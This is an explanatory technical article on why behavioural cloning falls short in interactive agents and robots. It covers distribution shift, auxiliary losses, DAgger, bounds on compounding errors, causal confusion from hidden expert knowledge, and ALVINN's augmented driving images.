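# Why imitating human actions often falls short in interactive agents, and what auxiliary losses add

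## Behavioural cloning, distribution shift and auxiliary losses: the basic ideas

Imitation learning is a family of methods that train a robot, game character or software agent from examples of someone else doing the task. In the simplest method, developers record people doing the task and train a neural network to predict, at each moment, what the person did next. The agent then takes whatever action the network predicts.

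An agent might learn in this way to fetch objects around a house. When someone asks for a cup, it crosses the room, reaches out and closes its gripper slightly too far to the left, and the cup tips over and rolls away. The people in the recordings were good at picking up cups, so no recording shows a closed, empty gripper beside a rolling cup, or what a person would do next. The agent still has to output an action. Since lifting nearly always followed a closed gripper in the recordings, it may well lift its arm and carry nothing back across the room. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use a missed grasp like this as the running example in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control. They add that the miss does not reveal its cause, which may have been an outdated estimate of the cup's position, an unsuitable grip or a late movement.

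### Policies, demonstrations and rollouts

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent has observed to a probability for each possible action. Given the last few camera images, a policy might assign 0.7 to "move forward", 0.2 to "turn left" and the remaining 0.1 to all other actions. The agent then either samples an action according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one.

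A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions produced by an expert, which can be a human or a computer program. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes teleoperation as the most direct way to make one. A person steers the robot or character with a joystick or keyboard, so the recording contains the same kind of observations and commands that the policy will handle later. If people demonstrate a movement with their own hands instead, a robot may be physically unable to copy it, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) notes.

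A rollout is a run in which the policy acts and its actions determine what it observes next. Interactive competence means success at the task in rollouts with a person or an environment that reacts, not accuracy in predicting recorded actions.

### The cloning loss

Behavioural cloning is supervised training of a policy to predict the demonstrator's next action from the observations so far. A loss is a number that measures how poor a network's outputs are, and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), trained agents in a simulated playroom with this version of the cloning loss:

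$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t}\mid o_{n,\le t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy they define. The index $n$ counts the $B$ demonstrations used in one training step, and $t$ counts the moments of a demonstration from 0 to its end at $T$. The action the person took at moment $t$ of demonstration $n$ is $a_{n,t}$, and $o_{n,\le t}$ is everything observed up to and including that moment. The vertical bar means "given", so $\pi_\theta(a_{n,t}\mid o_{n,\le t})$ is the probability that the policy assigned to the person's action given those observations. The negative natural logarithm turns that probability into a loss. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.1 for 0.9, about 0.7 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01, so a confident wrong prediction adds far more to the loss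 than a hesitant one.

The probability that the policy would reproduce a whole recording is the product, over every moment, of the probability that the policy picks the recorded action and the probability that the environment responds with the recorded next observation. We take the logarithm to turn this product into a sum. The environment's terms in the sum do not depend on $\theta$, so the derivation drops them. This is valid, but it also means that cloning needs no information about how the world would have responded to a different action.

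For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, developers commonly use the squared distance between the predicted action and the person's as the loss. Up to constants, this equals the negative log-probability of the person's action if the policy's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width. Many recent robot policies instead start from random numbers and refine them step by step into an action. Their training loss measures how well the network removes noise from a recorded action, rather than the error in the final action sent to the motors.

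### Whose situations enter the average

The formula averages over recordings, and so over situations that people reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the consequence in two expressions. Write $\ell(s,\pi)$ for the disagreement between policy and expert in situation $s$, $d_{\pi^*}$ for the distribution of situations the expert reaches, and $d_\pi$ for the distribution the policy reaches by itself. Cloning minimises the first quantity below, while an agent in use needs the second to be small:

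$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\,\ell(s,\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\,\ell(s,\pi)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means "average over", and the two expressions differ only in the subscript. In the second, changing the policy also changes the situations being averaged over. Standard statistical guarantees for supervised learning assume that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. That is reasonable for a program that labels photographs, since a mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next, but it fails for an agent whose mistakes, such as knocking over a cup, change the situations it faces next.

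An invented example shows how much the subscript can matter. Suppose a policy picks a wrong action 1% of the time in the situations that people reach and 60% of the time after a missed grasp. Its error on recordings is 1%. If a fifth of the time in its own rollouts comes after a missed grasp, the same policy's error in those rollouts is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60%, or 12.8%.

Disagreement with the expert is also an imperfect measure of task failure. An agent that walks round the table the other way from the expert still brings the cup, but one that is a centimetre off when it grasps the cup does not. Ross and colleagues therefore measure task performance separately, and show that in the worst case a cloned policy's shortfall relative to the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

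### Distribution shift and ordinary error

Every trained network does somewhat worse on new examples than on those it trained on. For example, its prediction of a person's next move may be slightly off when a new person fetches a new cup in a new room. Developers measure this error, called the held-out error, by testing the network on demonstrations kept out of training. Distribution shift, which much of the literature calls covariate shift, is the difference between the situations in the demonstrations and those the policy encounters in its own rollouts. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this shift, because a person produced them too.

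*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives a formula in which the gap between agent and expert disappears if the policy matches the expert's action probabilities exactly, so ordinary error is one thing that starts the drift. Santana lists others, including sensor noise, control delays and sloppy demonstrations. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) attribute the difference between held-out error and performance in use to covariate shift, which worsens when an agent's decisions feed back into its later inputs.

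*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) shows how far held-out error and task success can diverge. Cowling trained four types of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a cheap robot arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. He then measured their error on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared it with their success in 930 rollouts on the real arm. Within each type, more demonstrations brought lower held-out error and more successes. Across types, however, lower error went with fewer successes, and the policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts.

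Part of that reversal is an artefact, because Cowling had to score some policies over 24 steps ahead and others over 100, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. A cleaner comparison is between SmolVLA and π0.5, two pretrained policies that he scored over the same 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Almost all of the difference came from whether the arm moved at all. In rollouts where it moved, the success rates were 71% and 73%.

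The most common failure in the study was that the arm never left its rest position. This happened in 96% of the rollouts of the policy with the lowest held-out error. It cannot happen in a held-out demonstration, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. The likely cause is that people pause before they start, so "stay still" is the right prediction for most of the opening frames. A policy that stays still then receives the same image and makes the same prediction again, so a small error on the recordings makes the whole rollout fail. When Cowling cut the idle opening from the training data, successes rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70.

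The room was dimmer during the rollouts than during the demonstrations, so some of the distribution shift did not come from the robot's own actions. Held-out error still predicted success well among the SmolVLA rollouts that got started. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a driving simulator, calls low held-out loss necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability. It is clearly not sufficient, but "necessary" looks too strong for the policies that refine noise into actions. In Cowling's runs, these policies' held-out loss rose two- to five-fold during training while the error of the actions they produced fell by up to 29%.

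### What an auxiliary loss is

An auxiliary loss is a training objective added to action prediction that shapes the same network but is not itself the task. In general form:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{extra}}(\theta)$$

Developers choose the weight $\lambda$. Training the network to make an extra prediction changes the agent's actions because both outputs depend on the same early layers. These layers turn pictures and words into an internal description, a list of numbers called features. One small output part, or head, turns the features into action probabilities, and a second head turns them into the extra prediction. Each training step uses both losses to adjust the early layers. This changes the features the action head receives, and therefore the action. Developers can delete the second head after training and keep the effect.

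Suppose the fetching agent is also trained to name the object in its gripper. Cloning alone might learn features that encode only whether the gripper is closed, since a closed gripper nearly always held something in the recordings. Naming the object requires features that distinguish a cup between the fingers from a cup beside them. After a missed grasp, these features would resemble those from just before a grasp, so the action head might output another reach for the cup. This isn't guaranteed, because the extra loss adds no examples of recovery and any benefit comes from better generalisation.

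Missed grasps led Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) to try extra losses in *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model Fine-Tuning with Structured Stage and Keyframe Supervision*. They had noticed that failures cluster around the moments when a gripper opens or closes, so they added two heads to the model. One classifies each moment as free movement or handling, and the other predicts the arm's joint positions at the next opening or closing. Each head's loss has a weight of 0.01, chosen to balance its scale against the main loss. On ten simulated two-armed tasks, with 100 rollouts per task, average success rose from 52.4% to 59.8%, with gains on every task. The comparison policy had the same base model, demonstrations and training recipe, but the match is imperfect because the new policy keeps two additional input tokens after training.

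Choosing the weight involves a trade-off. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a driving study, describes the extremes for a network whose main part drives the car by refining noise into an action. An extra head predicts the expert's controls directly, which gives the visual features a shorter route to those controls, but it never drives. With no weight on the extra head, the method is the original one. As nearly all the weight moves to it, the main part gets too little training.

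### Four kinds of added information

Researchers have added many things to cloning, often several at once. It helps to sort them by the information they bring.

| Kind | Information added | Who produced the situations | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Extra objectives on the same demonstrations | The demonstrator | Auxiliary loss |
| (b) | Extra labels or simulator facts | The demonstrator | Auxiliary loss |
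| (c) | Observed consequences of the agent's own actions | The agent | Mixed case |
| (d) | Reward or correction on the agent's own rollouts | The agent | A different kind of training |

More demonstrations of the same sort fall outside the table, since they change the amount of information and leave its kind alone.

Xu and colleagues stay within (a), because they compute both sets of labels from gripper readings already in the recordings. The language-matching loss in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* also stays within (a). It is a contrastive loss, which trains a network to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones. A classifier receives a picture and an instruction and predicts whether they come from the same episode. This works because an instruction such as "Lift a red robot" makes a red object near the centre of the picture more likely.

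A future-prediction loss, which trains the network to predict later observations or a compressed form of them, also belongs to (a) when those observations come from the demonstrations. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) add a head that predicts a compressed form of later recorded camera frames from the features of the current one, and they discard the head after training. The boundary of (a) is not perfectly sharp, though, because targets compressed by a network pretrained on other images contain some outside knowledge.

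The playroom agents also had a loss of kind (b). A second classifier had to distinguish descriptions of coloured objects in view from descriptions of objects out of view. The simulator supplied the correct labels during training, but the agents had no access to them in use. People could have supplied similar labels by hand, at greater expense.

Both kinds of loss train the agent only on situations the demonstrator encountered. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* acknowledges that such losses can help a policy respond sensibly to unfamiliar inputs but cannot train it to return to familiar ones, or "get back on the rails". This argument is based on how the losses work, and it doesn't rule out large gains where the problem was poor perception. DeepMind's own evaluations found that auxiliary losses and interactive training both helped.

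In (c), the agent acts, and the training data record what happened next. For example, a network might learn from its own attempts that closing the gripper to the left of a cup leaves the cup on the table. The objective has the same form as an auxiliary loss, a weighted prediction term, but the data now include missed grasps. (c) is a mixed case because the data still don't include any evaluation of the attempt or example of a better action.

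Kind (d) trains the agent on situations it reached itself, using either correction or reinforcement learning. In DAgger, a correction method introduced by Ross and colleagues, the current policy acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and a new policy trains on these pairs together with the old demonstrations. The loss can still be the cloning loss, but it is now averaged over a different set of situations. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on reward earned in its own rollouts. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), even the reward comes from demonstrations. A second network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent earns more reward the harder the two are to tell apart. Some developers add a weighted term of this kind to the cloning loss, which makes it look like an auxiliary loss on paper, but it differs in kind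 because it is averaged over situations the agent reached.

The gains from (d) can be large. Gao and colleagues cite HIL-SERL, a system for real robots in which people step in during practice and a classifier rewards success. Its mean success rate was 100%, compared with 49.7% for the imitation baseline. Because the system used both corrections and reward, this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

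## How small errors compound, and when they do not

Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action in 1% of the situations that a demonstrator reaches. The effect on a whole task depends mostly on what happens after the first wrong action. If the agent soon returns to familiar situations, it loses a step or two. If it never returns, one early mistake spoils every later step, and doubling the length of the task can increase the total loss up to fourfold.

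### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on this loss. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's average chance of choosing differently from the expert, measured in situations the expert reaches. Along the expert's path, the chance of at least one wrong choice is at most $\varepsilon T$, because the chance that any of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their chances. Until that first wrong choice, the policy and the expert do exactly the same thing. Afterwards the argument assumes the worst, which adds a cost of at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

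$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the cloned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert. An agent cannot lose more than all $T$ steps, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the extra cost as at most the smaller of $T$ and $\varepsilon T^2$, up to a constant factor. If the agent could undo every mistake at once, each would cost a single step, and the expected loss would be just the expected number of mistakes, $\varepsilon T$.

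A step counts as lost if the agent makes a mistake on it or has not yet recovered from an earlier one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $T = 100$ and isolated mistakes, the agent loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average.

Now suppose the agent never recovers. The first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $0.01 \times 0.99^{t-1}$, and it then loses that step and all later ones, $101-t$ in total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.01\,(0.99)^{t-1}(101-t) \;=\; 100-\sum_{t=1}^{100}0.99^{t} \;\approx\; 100-62.8 \;=\; 37.2$$

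The middle expression gives the same number more quickly. Step $t$ is good only if the first $t$ choices were all correct, which has probability $0.99^t$.

Finally, suppose that after each lost step the agent has a one-half chance of being back on course at the next. Write $p_t$ for the chance that step $t$ is lost, with $p_0=0$. Then

$$p_t = 0.5\,p_{t-1} + 0.01\,(1-p_{t-1}), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{100} p_t \approx 1.94$$

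Within a few steps, $p_t$ settles near 0.01/0.51, or 0.0196. This makes sense because the agent now loses 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 steps on average for each mistake, and it makes slightly fewer than one such mistake per task.

| Average steps lost | ε = 0.01, T = 100 | ε = 0.01, T = 200 | ε = 0.001, T = 100 | ε = 0.001, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated mistakes | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Recovery with probability ½ per step | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
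| No recovery | 37 | 114 | 4.9 | 19 |

Doubling the task's length doubles the loss in the top two rows. In the bottom row, it nearly quadruples the loss when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, consistent with the bound, which grows with the square of the length. The loss grows more slowly when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 because most of the longer tasks go wrong well before the end.

The bound is only moderately pessimistic. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use receives its own previous output. Their formula for this example gives about 29 wrong outputs at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$.

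They also give a bound that accounts for recovery. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total cost of a policy that errs at rate $\varepsilon$ exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon$. The proof starts with the expert in control of the whole task and switches control to the policy one step at a time. Each switch adds cost only if the policy's choice at that step differs from the expert's, and then it adds at most $u$. In the one-half recovery example, $u$ is about 2, so the bound is 2 lost steps, close to the 1.94 above.

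$\varepsilon$ now has to be the error rate in the policy's own rollouts. A person can easily reopen a gripper and reach again after missing a cup, so $u$ is small for that task. But a clone's error rate can be far higher in rollouts than on the demonstrations, as in the earlier example, where it was 12.8% in rollouts and 1% on the demonstrations.

### DAgger, step by step

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a way to reduce the error rate in the policy's own rollouts. It works as follows:

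1. The expert performs the task several times, and developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy performs the task.
3. The expert gives the action he or she would have taken in every situation the policy reached. The agent doesn't carry out these actions. They serve only as labels.
4. Developers add the labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
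5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the fetching agent misses the cup in round two, the expert labels the frames after the miss with "open the gripper" and "move right", so the training set contains recoveries from round three on. Early policies can be so poor that they reach situations no later policy will meet. Developers may therefore let the expert control some of the steps at first and fewer in later rounds, although Ross and colleagues found that using expert control only in the first round often worked best. In their tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

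The proof relies on the old data. It treats training as a repeated game in which the learner chooses a policy each round, then observes its loss on the situations that policy reached. A learner that always picks the best policy for all past rounds together does nearly as well on average as the best single policy chosen with hindsight. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average loss of that best single policy over $N$ rounds. Once $N$ is roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one policy in the sequence has a total task loss that exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant.

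This guarantee is strong only when $u$ and $\varepsilon_N$ are small. If one wrong action can ruin the task beyond even the expert's ability to recover, as at the edge of a cliff, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case no method that queries the expert can improve on cloning. $\varepsilon_N$ is small only if a single policy can agree with the expert across all the states the rollouts have visited.

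### A guarantee that does not worsen with length

These results encouraged the view that cloning suffers from long tasks and that interaction with the expert is the cure. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too simple. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss given earlier, known as the log loss, and they need three further assumptions. The set $\Pi$ of policies that the network can represent must include the expert. The total reward for a task must lie between 0 and some $R$ that doesn't grow with $T$, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. And the policy must use the same parameters at every step, so that longer tasks do not mean more to learn. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

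$$\text{shortfall in expected reward} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the set. The length $T$ does not appear. As an invented example, take a million possible policies, $R = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 demonstrations. The success rate is then at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. (Real networks have infinitely many settings, for which the theory uses other measures of complexity.)

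The older bound is still true. It limits how much a given error per step can hurt performance, whereas the new one starts from a given number of demonstrations. In the worked example, a 1% error at every step puts a mistake in 63% of hundred-step rollouts. Under the new result's assumptions, enough demonstrations would reduce that share to 1%, which at $T = 100$ requires an error per step of about 0.01%. Keeping the share at 1% on longer tasks requires an even smaller error per step.

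A policy's average error per step can shrink as demonstrations get longer, even without more of them, because a longer demonstration offers more chances to catch a bad policy. An average error of 1% might be spread evenly over all demonstrations, or it might come from 1% of demonstrations in which the policy is wrong throughout. Evenly spread errors ruin many rollouts, but they show up in nearly every demonstration. Concentrated errors are hard to find, but they ruin only one rollout in a hundred. The older argument that small errors compound combines the two worst cases, treating errors as being as hard to find as concentrated ones and as damaging as evenly spread ones.

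Foster and colleagues avoid this by measuring the chance of any disagreement over a complete rollout. Minimising the log loss chooses the policy that gives complete recordings the highest probability, so it controls this chance directly. The chance is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, since both follow the same path until they first disagree. A disagreement reduces the total reward by at most $R$, so the bound on lost reward has no extra factor of $T$.

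If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the maximum total reward $R$ equals the number of steps $T$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can improve on this for every set of policies, even if it can query the expert and mistakes are easy to undo. If the policy does not share parameters across steps, the shortfall again grows with the square of $T$, and DAgger can have an advantage. If the expert does not always choose the same action in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow with the square of $T$ when each step can earn up to 1, even with shared parameters.

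Their experiments mostly fit this account. They trained expert networks by reinforcement learning, trained new networks of the same design to imitate them, and then lengthened the tasks. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone fell no further behind the expert as the task grew longer. The gap did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where the measured complexity of the expert network also rose with length. Because both networks had the same design, the clone was guaranteed to be able to represent the expert, which nobody can guarantee when the demonstrator is human.

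### Continuous actions

Both analyses count exact disagreements. That suits a choice between words or buttons, but a predicted steering angle never exactly matches the expert's, so every step counts as a mistake, however close the prediction. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) instead measure the distance between the predicted and expert actions, and find that errors can compound much more in the worst case.

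Errors can compound exponentially even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially both with the expert in control and with no control at all. Their result covers policies that are smooth, respond only to the current situation, and add either no random noise or the same noise everywhere. For some such problems, the error of any of these policies in use is at least on the order of $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of steps. This factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

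A toy version shows how this can happen in a stable system. Let $x$ be the drift from a desired line and $u$ the agent's correction. In world A the next drift is $0.5x + u$, and the expert chooses $u = -x$. In world B the controls are reversed, so the next drift is $0.5x - u$, and the expert chooses $u = x$. Each expert turns $x$ into $-0.5x$, so the drift dies away. But using world A's rule in world B turns $x$ into $1.5x$, and a drift of 0.01 grows to 0.58 after ten steps. If the experts never drift while recording, both worlds produce identical demonstrations, with $x = 0$ throughout.

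In the toy example, an agent could avoid compounding errors by doing nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues rule this out by building problems in which doing nothing would badly miss the expert's actions even on the demonstrations. Whichever rule the learner picks, it amplifies small errors in some environment consistent with those demonstrations. In a simulation of one such problem, zero and random control started out worse than the learned policies but ended up better than all of them, because their errors did not accumulate.

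This result covers specially constructed cases and does not show how often real robots encounter them. Even in these cases, ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. More complex policies, including ones that refine noise into actions or commit to several actions at a time, can also avoid the compounding errors. If the system itself is unstable, however, no type of policy avoids exponential error growth in the worst case without interaction or more varied demonstrations.

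### When no available policy matches the expert

Human demonstrators often see things that the robot's cameras don't capture, or remember something that the policy's input leaves out. A small language model may be unable to reproduce a large one. In these cases the policy class $\Pi$ does not contain the expert, and the guarantee that does not depend on length no longer holds. The literature calls this misspecification.

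In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compare the policy's distribution over complete rollouts with the expert's, using a squared distance that is zero when the two are identical. If the best available policy is at squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, cloning with the log loss can return one at a squared distance of order $\varepsilon^2T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$ and $T = 500$, cloning can pick a policy that often behaves quite differently from the expert even when a nearly perfect one is available. They prove that any objective that adds up losses step by step has this problem, including those that interactive methods use. An estimator that compares whole rollouts removes the factor of $T$, but it takes too much computation to use in practice.

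Interaction can still help for reasons largely unrelated to episode length. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's choice at step one follows a very complicated pattern, while step two offers an easy correction for any choice. DAgger can learn the correction from a handful of episodes without learning the pattern, which cloning has to learn.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. The learner only needs to represent the expert's value function, not its policy. The value function gives the reward to expect from each action if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert alternates between two equally good routes by some obscure rule, its policy is complicated, but its value function can be simpler because both routes have the same value. The method queries the expert in the states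 the learner reaches, and the paper proves that learning from recordings alone cannot achieve the same result in general. In tests with an expert network 64 units wide, the advantage over cloning and DAgger was greatest when the learner's network was much narrower.

If the learner cannot do what the expert does, it also matters where it practises. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) analyses learners that interact with the environment and improve their policy locally, starting from selected situations. An expert might cross a gap on a tightrope, which the learner will never manage. The learner should then also practise from situations reached by good policies that it can carry out, such as points along a bridge.

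Experts also make mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suppose that with probability $\eta$ at each step a random action replaces the expert's, and that the learner should match the expert without these slips. The number of recordings that cloning needs then grows exponentially with the task's length $T$, roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, which is the average number of recordings it takes to get one without slips. With slips on 5% of steps, that average is about 170 for a 100-step task and 28,000 for a 200-step task. If the expert instead labels the learner's own rollouts, a slip spoils one label but doesn't change the path, so the requirement grows only polynomially. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics problems, the interactive methods clearly outperformed cloning with a noisy expert and did about as well with a clean one.

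*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) shows that learning from recordings of the teacher can have guarantees as good as learning from the student's own rollouts, so interaction is not always an advantage. This result applies when the student is scored by how unlikely its rollouts would be under the teacher. That score penalises the student for taking actions the teacher would avoid, but not for leaving out some of the teacher's habits.

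They also point out that DAgger-style training can fail because it evaluates each new candidate policy on situations that earlier policies reached. A good candidate may lose the comparison because it does badly in a situation that it would almost never enter but that a poor earlier policy often reached. In their two-policy example, training that starts from the poor policy never switches to the good one. Their correction gives less weight to situations that the candidate itself would rarely reach.

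### Actions mistaken for evidence

A policy can match every recording and still fail if the demonstrator knew something that the agent cannot observe. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two closed boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and opens the right box every time. In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

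An agent trained on these recordings opens either box with probability one half, which is reasonable for an agent that can't see inside. The trouble starts once it has acted. Write $\theta$ for the box with the prize and $a$ for the box opened. By the statistics of the recordings, after opening box 1,

$$P(\theta{=}1\mid a{=}1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1$$

The agent therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although it chose at random and the correct probability is one half. In the recordings, the expert's action was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew its location. The network has learned to apply the same rule to the agent's actions, even though the agent does not know where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

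The correct calculation treats the agent's own action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, meaning a choice made without knowledge of $\theta$. It leaves out the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$. With $o$ for what the agent observes after acting, the two rules are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a) \qquad\qquad P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

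The harm grows when the agent has to try again. Suppose there are two options, 1 and 2, and the better one succeeds on 60% of attempts and the worse one on 40%. The expert knows which is better and picks it 90% of the time. The agent happens to try option 1 twice and fails both times.

| Probability that option 1 is better | Own action counted as evidence | Own action treated as an intervention |
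|---|---|---|
| Before acting | 50% | 50% |
| After choosing option 1 | 90% | 50% |
| After it fails | 86% | 40% |
| After choosing it again and failing again | 97% | 31% |

The two failures should have lowered the estimate to 31%. But each choice of option 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by nine, and each failure reduces them by only a third, so the agent becomes more certain of option 1 as it keeps failing.

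Ortega and colleagues ran a similar test with five options, where one gave a reward 75% of the time and the other four 25%. When the agent counted its own actions as evidence, it settled mainly on a wrong option in two of three runs, and in one of those it chose the same wrong option in 19 of 20 rounds. When it treated its actions as interventions, it settled mostly on the right option in all three runs. Three runs are too few to measure how often this happens, but the pattern follows from the formulas.

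In this failure, no policy limited to the agent's observations can make the expert's choices, so the guarantee by Foster and colleagues doesn't apply. A larger network or more recordings of the same kind would not fix it. The failure does not involve drift, and it also differs from the tendency of some driving policies to copy their last action.

The remedy resembles DAgger, in which the agent acts and an expert, who here knows $\theta$, labels each step with the action to take. The earlier actions in the training data are then the agent's own, so they carry no hidden information. Recordings alone generally cannot replace the expert. If the agent departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would happen next, and another recording that begins with the agent's action may come from a task with a different $\theta$.

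The size of the problem depends on what the agent can observe. The problem is negligible if the instruction and the camera image make clear which cup to fetch, but it could be serious if the demonstrator remembered which drawer the cup was in.

### What an extra loss on the same demonstrations can change

An auxiliary loss on recorded demonstrations adds no examples of recovering from mistakes. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that even unlimited recordings cannot determine the expert's actions in a new environment if the situations the expert would encounter there never occur in the recordings. They study changed environments, but the same reasoning applies to situations that an agent reaches through its own mistakes. Their method keeps several policies that all fit the demonstrations and stops the agent as soon as the policies disagree.

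The exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth, simple policy, whatever losses it uses. An extra loss also doesn't automatically stop an agent from treating its own actions as evidence about hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues suggest that predicting observations might be a useful auxiliary loss, but only alongside an expert who labels the agent's own path. A head trained instead to name the hidden drawer could learn to infer the drawer from the demonstrator's movements, and in a rollout it would infer it from the agent's own movements.

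Many policies fit the same demonstrations, and an extra loss can influence which one training selects. After missing the cup, some of these policies would reach for it again, and others would lift an empty gripper. The loss for naming the object in the gripper, described earlier, could favour the policies that reach again.

In the hundred-step example, recovery could matter more than accuracy. Without recovery, halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces the average number of steps lost from 37 to about 22. Keeping the error rate at 1% but giving the agent a one-in-ten chance of recovery at each step reduces it to about 8, and a one-half chance reduces it to 1.9. Error on held-out demonstrations would fall if the error rate halved, but it would not change if the auxiliary loss improved only recovery.

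## Driving: policies that copy the last action, and losses that penalise collisions

Researchers first saw cloned policies fail in their own rollouts in work on self-driving vehicles, and they have still diagnosed the failure most closely in driving. Recordings of human driving are plentiful, and researchers can test a policy in a simulator without endangering anyone.

### ALVINN and the shifted images

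ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (*ALVINN*, 1989) trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, and it then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Even then, he warned that a network trained on human driving would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

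The first version also included a precaution against copying. One input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one output had to indicate the same for the current image. The two almost always agree, so Pomerleau set the input to random values early in training to keep the network from copying it to the output.

He then switched to training on a person's live driving, and the missing recoveries became a practical problem. To solve it, Pomerleau's software in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) used the camera's known position and angle to turn each image into 14 others, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointed up to 6 degrees off course. A simple steering model then gave the correct direction for each new image, which was the direction that would bring the van to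 the point the person was heading for. If that point is 10 metres ahead and the van appears to be 1 metre too far right, it has to head about 6 degrees further left. A variant in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) used only sideways shifts, seven in each direction. After about five minutes of watching a person drive at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at 20, the van's top speed.

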